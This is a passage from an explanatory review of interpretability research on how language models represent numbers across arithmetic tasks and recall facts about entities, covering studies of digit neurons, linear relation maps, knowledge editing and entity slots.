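| Digits | 87.4% | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

A score of 0.145 on this measure, which Li and Subramani also used to compare circuits, means that about a quarter of the neurons selected for digits were also selected for English words. Two random sets would score about 0.005, so even the Italian overlap is well above chance. Most of the selected neurons still differed.

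The models with more overlap were also more accurate in English and Spanish. Within each format, a model was more likely to answer a problem correctly when it used the digit neurons more. When it hardly used them, it was almost always wrong, but using them didn't guarantee a right answer.

The two studies may disagree partly because they chose their problems differently. Naganna and colleagues identified circuits from problems that the models solved, while de Varda and colleagues also included the many problems that the models failed. When a model solves a problem in a new format, it may usually do so by converting the numbers into a form that the existing neurons can use. Reuse would then be common among solved problems but rare across all problems.

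### Does one number representation serve every operation?

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix on six tasks in GPT-J. They replaced the vector for a number with an approximation of the correct vector and measured how much the correct answer's score rose. They also tried the same number of directions as the helix uses, chosen only because the vectors varied most along them.

| Task | Whole vector | Directions of most variation | Helix |
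|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix captured most of the effect for addition and subtraction but only about two thirds for multiplication by 1.5. Some operations therefore seem to use information about the number that the helix leaves out. The researchers fitted a new helix for each task, so these results show that a similar shape works for several operations, but not that the operations read the same directions.

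Comparison may depend on different information again. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that models compare quantities using one subspace for the difference between the numbers and another for the difference between the units. For example, when comparing 3 km with 500 m on a base-10 logarithmic scale, 500 exceeds 3 by 2.2, but a kilometre exceeds a metre by 3, so 3 km is larger. Swaps in these two subspaces changed the models' decisions more than swaps in subspaces for each quantity's overall size. The last digit rarely matters in such a comparison, so comparison might share only the rough-size part of addition.

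Juan and colleagues come closest to testing the same number across operations. They gave Gemma4-12B addition and subtraction problems with the same answers, as text and as images. In each of these four conditions, they found 22 directions near the end of the network that control the answer. They then used the directions from one condition to swap answers in another. In the table, 0% means the borrowed directions worked no better than random ones, and 100% means they worked as well as the condition's own.

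| What differs between the conditions | Same directions | After rotating and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | 77% | 83% |
| Text or image | 53% | 91% |
| Both | 38% | 81% |

The network thus represents the results of addition and subtraction along mostly the same directions, while it arranges numbers from text and images similarly but in different orientations. A later component with fixed weights can't read both orientations equally well, so the 91% is evidence of similar structure, not of one shared representation.

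In this experiment, the operations are the writers of the number, and the only reader tested is the process that outputs the answer. That process has separate parts because Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time. Of the 22 directions, nine help to choose the current digit, and the output step can't detect the other 13. When the researchers swapped the number along those 13 directions for another with the same first digit, such as 57 for 52, the model still wrote the 5, and its next digit matched the new number in 77.6% of cases. Computations at two successive steps therefore use the same result, but largely through different directions. Juan and colleagues found the same pattern in a second model, Ministral-3-14B.

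None of these experiments makes a single change to an operand and then checks how it affects a sum, a parity judgment and a comparison. The closest attempt on Claude, which swapped number words across four questions, failed in all 48 trials. A better version would find the operand's direction using addition alone, then apply the same edit while the model answers each of the three questions about a text such as "The box holds 36 books."

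| Number after the swap | Plus 59 | Even? | More than 40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 (no change) | 95 | Yes | No |
| 37 | 96 | No | No |
| 46 | 105 | Yes | Yes |
| 47 | 106 | No | Yes |

If all three answers matched every row, the three operations would probably be using one representation. If the edits changed the sum and the parity correctly but never the comparison, the comparison would probably be getting the number's size from a separate source.

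### Wide reuse without a general algorithm

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, treats the 28 neurons in Llama as a general and reliable algorithm. On this view, the model should handle new kinds of addition as long as it keeps using these neurons. However, models often didn't use their usual circuit in the tests with number words, and Llama could compute the sum in "twenty months after October" and still name the wrong month. Feucht and colleagues tested only numbers up to 100 and didn't test counting backwards.

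The last-digit table in Haiku shows why wide reuse and generality are different properties. A complete table needs only 100 entries, one for each ordered pair of digits. It gives the right last digit for whole numbers of any length, so it can help with a citation, a price or a time if the rest of the network supplies the two digits in the right form.

For 3,636 + 5,959, the table again gives a final 5, which leaves 9,585, 9,595 and 9,605 among the possible answers. To choose 9,595, the rough-size path would have to estimate a sum of nearly 10,000 to within 5, whereas for 36 + 59 it had to estimate a sum of about 100 to within 5. A general algorithm would apply the table to each column of digits and carry the 1s, so it would work for numbers of any length. A model could use the 6 + 9 feature correctly in every citation it reads and still add long numbers incorrectly.

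## Worked case: facts about one entity

In factual recall, a model may answer many questions about one entity, whereas in the arithmetic examples it used one operation on many numbers. For example, a model may be asked what instrument Miles Davis played, where he was born or what kind of music he made. It could produce all three answers from one internal representation of him.

Researchers usually split a fact into a subject (Miles Davis), a relation (plays the instrument) and an attribute (trumpet). The prompt gives the first two, and the model has to supply the third.

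### From a name to an answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied how GPT-2 and GPT-J recall facts, such as when completing "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. They describe recall as a three-step process.

In the first step, early layers add many attributes to the vector at the last token of the subject's name. Geva and colleagues converted this vector into token scores at every layer and measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose to nearly 50% in later layers. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor", though each prompt requires only one fact. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at this token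 reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off the attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

Next, the last token of the prompt receives information about the relation, and then about the subject. When the researchers blocked the last token from attending to the words outside the subject's name, the probability of the right answer fell by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the name lowered it by up to 60%, and this mattered most in later layers.

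Finally, attention heads extract the attribute. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer wrote the answer into the last token's vector more strongly than any other word. In these cases, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads did more than copy that vector's top-ranked word.

The attention heads also store some of the knowledge. In about 30% of the cases where GPT-2's attention extracted the answer, the weights of some head already linked the subject to the attribute. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLP layers matter most in GPT-style models, but attention matters more in models based on Qwen.

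### One entity, many readers

When a prompt begins with a name, the vector at the name is the same whatever question follows. If Geva and colleagues are right, all the heads used to answer questions about Miles Davis read this shared vector, and each extracts the information relevant to its own relation.

Some of this sharing is trivial, though, because the prompt states the name. The vector might also be little more than a list, with a separate computation reading each of "trumpet", "Illinois" and "jazz".

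If the relation comes before the name, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the vector at "Merkel" may already depend on that relation.

### A linear map for each relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how complicated the readers are. Let s be the vector at the subject's last token in some middle layer, and let F(s, c) be the final vector from which the model predicts the attribute, where c is the rest of the prompt. For each relation r, they approximated F by

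F(s, c) ≈ β W_r s + b_r

The matrix W_r describes how the final vector changes with small changes in s. It is calculated from the model's derivatives, averaged over eight examples of the relation. The vector b_r is constant for the relation, and β, a number above 1, corrects for slopes that came out too shallow.

They tested 47 relations, covering more than 10,000 facts, mainly on GPT-J. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects. The map did much worse when they applied it to the name's initial vector, before the early layers had added information to that vector.

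Other relations had no good linear map. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods tested matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The maps failed most often when the answers were names of people or companies, perhaps because there are too many possible answers to encode linearly in one layer.

To check that the model uses the information in the map, Hernandez and colleagues ran it backwards. If o is the final vector for "trumpet" and o′ the one for "guitar", the edit

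Δs = W_r⁻¹(o′ − o)

should change Miles Davis into a guitarist (in practice they used an approximate inverse). For almost all relations, such edits succeeded at least as often as the map predicted the model's answers, so the vector at the name does affect the output in roughly the way the map describes.

These maps are a concrete example of many readers, because each relation has its own matrix and all the matrices apply to the same vector s. Two matrices might read the same directions in s or entirely different ones. Hernandez and colleagues scored each edit only on the relation it was meant to change. A test of sharing would calculate Δs from the map for a city's country and then ask the model about the city's language and currency.

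They also found cases where an attribute was present but unused. For example, they stated twice in a prompt that the capital of England is Oslo, then had GPT-J complete the same sentence again. On almost 12,000 prompts of this kind, the model ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time. The relevant map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked it first 54% of the time.

### Answers that add up from separate sources

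Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, looked more closely at the extraction step, mainly in the model Pythia-2.8b. They found that several components each raise the scores of many words, instead of the model first selecting the right fact and then outputting it. The right answer scores highest because it is the one that all these components raise.

Some attention heads, called subject heads, read the subject's name and raise the scores of that subject's attributes. Relation heads read the question and raise the scores of all attributes of the right type, whichever subject the prompt names. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers at the last token mostly behave like relation heads. The following invented scores show how this works for "The Colosseum is in the country of".

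| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read from "Colosseum" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Read from "country of" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Neither source is enough alone, but Italy has the highest total when they are added together. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that models use this design because adding up several simple pieces of evidence takes fewer steps than one exact lookup. Their dataset was small and handwritten, though they found similar mechanisms in several other models.

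Many subject heads extract the same attributes whatever the question is. For example, on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still raises the score of "basketball". So a component can read the entity without affecting the answer to the current question, and a fan-out table that records only the score of the correct country would not show this. Recording the scores of several attributes on the same prompt would reveal such components.

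The relation heads, by contrast, don't read the entity. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the strongest relation heads with outputs from other prompts, average performance didn't fall. If an edit only destroyed the representation of the Colosseum, these heads would still favour countries, so the model might well name a wrong country even though the edit had inserted no new value.

One subject head extracted several related facts about countries, including currencies and cities. Like reader X in network E, such a head may help answer many different questions.

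### Changing one attribute at a time

Researchers can change a model's answer about a city's language without changing its answer about the city's continent, which may seem odd if all answers about the city come from one representation. Huang and colleagues tested such edits with their *RAVEL* benchmark. They changed the vector at the last token of a city's name, sometimes using values taken from a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city", which doesn't ask for any attribute. Such an edit can succeed only if the model has already recorded something about Tokyo that determines the answer.

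With ordinary DAS, a direction trained to change one attribute often changed others. The direction for continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Training the search to keep other answers unchanged removed most of these side effects. But latitude remained hard to separate from longitude, and country from language, for all five supervised methods.

This is a reason to be cautious in interpreting the failure to separate country from language. A city's latitude doesn't determine its longitude, so the model can't be computing one from the other. It may store both in a single representation of location, or the methods may fail to separate them because both answers are numbers in the same format.

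A model can represent a city's attributes separately and still derive them from one shared variable for the city, if it first recognises the city and then looks up its attributes. Suppose a network identifies Paris by layer 5 and, by layer 16, has written the city's language and continent along separate directions, where later heads read them. Replacing parts of the Paris vector with the corresponding parts for Tokyo would have these effects.

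| What the swap replaces | Language answer | Continent answer |
|---|---|---|
| The city's identity at layer 5 | Japanese | Asia |
| The language part at layer 16 | Japanese | Europe |
| The identity part at layer 16 | French | Europe |

The two answers share an early cause but no longer depend on the same representation at layer 16.

Some evidence from Llama2-7B supports this order. The country direction that Huang and colleagues found in the earliest layers didn't work on new cities. Directions found from layer 8 onward often changed the country, but at first only about half of the other answers stayed the same. By layer 16, about 80% did. We would expect this if the model gradually converts a city's identity into separate attributes, but the methods may also work better in later layers.

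These results count against one kind of sharing. In the later layers, a city's language and continent can't both depend only on a single value for its country, since a swap can change one without changing the other. The country swap on Claude, which changed four kinds of answer, doesn't contradict this, because France was the entity named in those prompts. That swap replaced the entity, not one attribute of a city.

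### Editing a fact and checking what follows

Researchers can also test for sharing through behaviour alone, by changing a fact in the model's weights and asking about its consequences. Suppose they train a model to say that Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan. If the model answers every question about her country from one representation, it should now give Japan's head of state, capital and currency.

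The benchmarks *MQuAKE* (2023) and *RippleEdits* (2024) showed that edited models often fail this test. According to *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026), researchers generally took the failures as a sign that models can't reason with new facts. The failures might also suggest that each answer has its own stored association, so that changing one doesn't change the others.

Shi's experiments point to a different explanation. In them, models had to answer two-step questions without writing out any reasoning, such as "Who is the head of state of the country Lena Hart is a citizen of?" The unnamed country that links the two steps is called the bridge, like Texas in the question about Dallas. After fine-tuning (further training on sentences that state the new fact), models recalled that fact 97% to 100% of the time and the second fact, who leads the country, 86% to 91% of the time.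 But they answered only about 30% of the two-step questions correctly, and in a quarter to a half of their errors they gave the bridge as the answer, such as "Japan" for a head of state.

To find out what the second step reads, Shi replaced the internal vector at the phrase that describes the bridge with the original model's vector for the new country, taken from a neutral sentence such as "This is about Japan". On fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions, this raised the accuracy of fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models from 21–28% to about 55%. When Shi inserted the vector for the old country or an unrelated one, accuracy never exceeded 20%. So the second step still worked, but fine-tuning had not given it the input it needed.

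Measurements of the vectors are consistent with this. At layer 24 of 28, the squared distance between the bridge's vector and the model's vector for the new country, relative to the size of the new country's vector, was 0.70 before the edit and 0.79 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning taught the model to output "Japan" when asked for Lena Hart's country, but it did not bring the model's internal description of her country closer to Japan.

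### Writing the fact in the form that the model reads

Shi then developed a training method, LEGIBLE, that writes the new fact into the representation that the second step uses. Let h be the edited model's vector at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and let e be the original model's vector for Japan at the same layer. Besides the usual training to state the fact, the method minimises

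‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Another term keeps the same phrases about other people where they were. The training includes no two-step questions. The table gives accuracy on 213 questions whose answer is never the newly written word. CaKE is an earlier editing method that adds practice questions written by another language model.

| Model | Original facts, before editing | Fine-tuning | CaKE | LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
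| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 27% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 30% | 34% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 30% | 31% | 63% |

The models combined facts written in this way more often than they combined their own. On *RippleEdits* questions of this form, LEGIBLE scored 49% to 63% across the three models, compared with 29% to 31% for CaKE. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, LEGIBLE scored 78% on the *MQuAKE* questions, compared with 38% for fine-tuning.

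The choice of target greatly affected accuracy, which was only 22% to 23% when Shi trained the bridge towards the direction that makes the model output "Japan" and kept everything else the same. The model therefore seems to represent the word it will output separately from the entity it reasons about, at least in these layers. Fine-tuning changes the representation of the word, but the second step reads the representation of the entity.

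This is good evidence that an inferred entity has a representation that readers for several relations can use, because LEGIBLE's training uses no information about the second-step question. It also means a failed ripple test is poor evidence against sharing, because an edit can add a new association beside the shared representation without changing it.

The scores pool questions about many different edits, so they don't show whether all the consequences of one edit change together. The edits also broke some correct answers about other subjects of the same relation. On Qwen2.5-7B, LEGIBLE preserved 66% of these answers, and fine-tuning preserved 42%.

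Unedited models don't always use the shared form either, since they combined their own facts only about half of the time. Shi also used LEGIBLE to rewrite facts that Qwen2.5-7B already knew. This added no new information, but it raised accuracy on two-step questions from 75% to 89%. Accuracy after fine-tuning on the same text was 57%.

Another method that Shi tested, AlphaEdit, writes a fact into the early MLP layers at the subject's name. It scored about 50% when the edited fact was the first step, but only 2% to 12% when the fact was about an entity that the model had to infer. So if the edit changes Japan's head of state, the model may give the new answer when the question names Japan but not when it describes Japan as Lena Hart's country. This is probably because the model infers the country only after the early layers have run. The computations that read a named entity may therefore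 differ in part from those that read an inferred one.

### Several routes to the same fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that can retrieve a fact. For a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they passed the vector at her name through only a few chosen layers. At the layers they skipped, they inserted the vector for another person, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name.

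They tested 2,000 prompts on each of two models. A single layer was usually not enough to retrieve the fact. The routes averaged about six steps in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the initial vector as a step. In 80% of cases for Llama and 83% for Qwen, a second set of layers could also retrieve the fact. These alternative routes were longer and ended much later in the network.

This is evidence against a single storage place, but not against a shared entity representation, because every route processes the same name and produces a vector that the rest of the model can use. When the researchers let a main route finish and then replaced the resulting vector with another entity's in all later layers, the model failed more than 99% of the time. It is also unclear whether models normally use the alternative routes. Some may matter only after an intervention, like the backup components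 described earlier.

A different result is more relevant to sharing. Hochman and colleagues took the vector from the end of the main route and inserted it into all later layers, while the earlier layers held another entity's vector. Llama then failed on 44.5% of the prompts and Qwen on 56%. In those cases, other tokens must also have read the entity at earlier stages, so the entity's representation is often spread over several layers.

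### Entity vectors that depend on the question

Unlike the models discussed so far, diffusion language models fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, and each token can read the words on both sides. An entity's vector can therefore include information about the question even when the question comes after the entity.

In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) found that the first attention layer of LLaDA-8B adds the wording of the relation to the vector at the entity's name, and the next eight MLP layers look up the fact from the combination. Restricting the name's attention in the first layer to the relation's words preserved 84% of that layer's effect on the answer. They found the same mechanism in Dream-7B.

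Two questions about Paris produce different vectors at "Paris", which counts against sharing in Ma and colleagues' strict sense. An edit that works for one question may therefore fail for the other. Guo and colleagues found that an edit based on a single sentence generalized poorly to other phrasings in LLaDA, with 54% success on *CounterFact*, a standard set of factual edits. Fitting one new value to many partly hidden versions of the sentence raised success to 68% in LLaDA, and from 72% to 99% in Dream.

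Although the vectors differ, they still have something in common. When the researchers removed the information about the relation that the first attention layer had added to the entity's vector, the vector no longer distinguished between four possible relations, but it still identified the entity every time. The model may therefore combine a common representation of the entity with the question and look up the fact from the result. Editing the entity's representation before it is combined with the question would test fan-out better than editing the combined vector.

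### Separate slots for the current and previous entity

Texts that describe several entities in a row provide clearer evidence against sharing. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", a model could store Alice's height at the words about her and again at the words about Bob. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied this in Qwen3-32B using 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters.

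Bogdan and Lindsey trained a set of probes in which several classifiers learned different ways of reading the same traits. One classifier specialised in the character the text was describing, and another in the previous character. They call these the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot. The two classifiers' weights had a correlation of only 0.11, so "this person is tall" and "the previous person was tall" lie along largely separate directions.

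The researchers then tested what each slot affects by copying activations between prompts or shifting them along a slot's directions.

| Question | Alice's slot at her own words | Alice's slot at Bob's words |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Affects the answer | Affects the answer |
| Is anyone in the list tall? | Affects the answer | Almost no effect |
| What is the tall character's name? | Affects the answer | Almost no effect |

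In another test, the model had to classify whether neighbouring characters had opposite traits. Changing the prior-entity slot at the second character's words could change its output to "opposite". But the model doesn't seem to use this slot for direct questions about a person, even though a probe can read the answer from it.

The two representations of Alice's trait count as copies because different computations read them and researchers can change them separately. Editing only the copy at the words about Alice, after the model has processed Bob, would leave the copy at Bob's words unchanged. An earlier edit could change both, because the model seems to derive the prior-entity slot from what it read about Alice. The slots are therefore evidence against a single representation that every computation reads, but both copies may still come from one source.

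The limits of the second slot may also affect behaviour. Bogdan and Lindsey gave models sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", in which one word has to carry information about two people. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance when asked who did what with which object, but much better when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled the combined sentences well, so newer models may have less restricted slots or another way of solving the problem.

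### Facts learned in one direction

A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer the question that starts from B, a failure known as the reversal curse. Suppose a model learns that the composer Ana Duarte wrote the symphony *Winter Tide*. It may name the symphony when asked about her, yet fail to name the composer when asked who wrote *Winter Tide*.

Chughtai and colleagues suggest a reason based on their account of recall. They propose that training enriches the representation of Ana Duarte and strengthens the heads that extract *Winter Tide* from it, but that neither change affects what the model retrieves when it reads the symphony's name. They describe their evidence for this as indirect and suggestive.

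Editing a fact in one direction also does little to improve answers to reversed questions. Guo and colleagues report that published editing methods for ordinary language models improved these answers by less than three percentage points. Editing one direction didn't help diffusion models either, even though they can read in both directions. The diffusion model LLaDA had 22.4% accuracy on reversed questions without an edit and 22.5% after a forward edit. Editing the reverse direction as well raised accuracy to 42.0%, and covering many versions of the sentence raised it to 63.2%.

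One-way facts are evidence against the model storing a fact in a single place that both questions use. The model could still have a shared representation of each entity, because the forward question starts from the composer and the reversed one from the symphony. Every question about Ana Duarte, for example, could use the same representation of her. But a world model should also store the connection between composer and symphony in a form that can be used from either end, and high fan-out from one entity doesn't show that it does.
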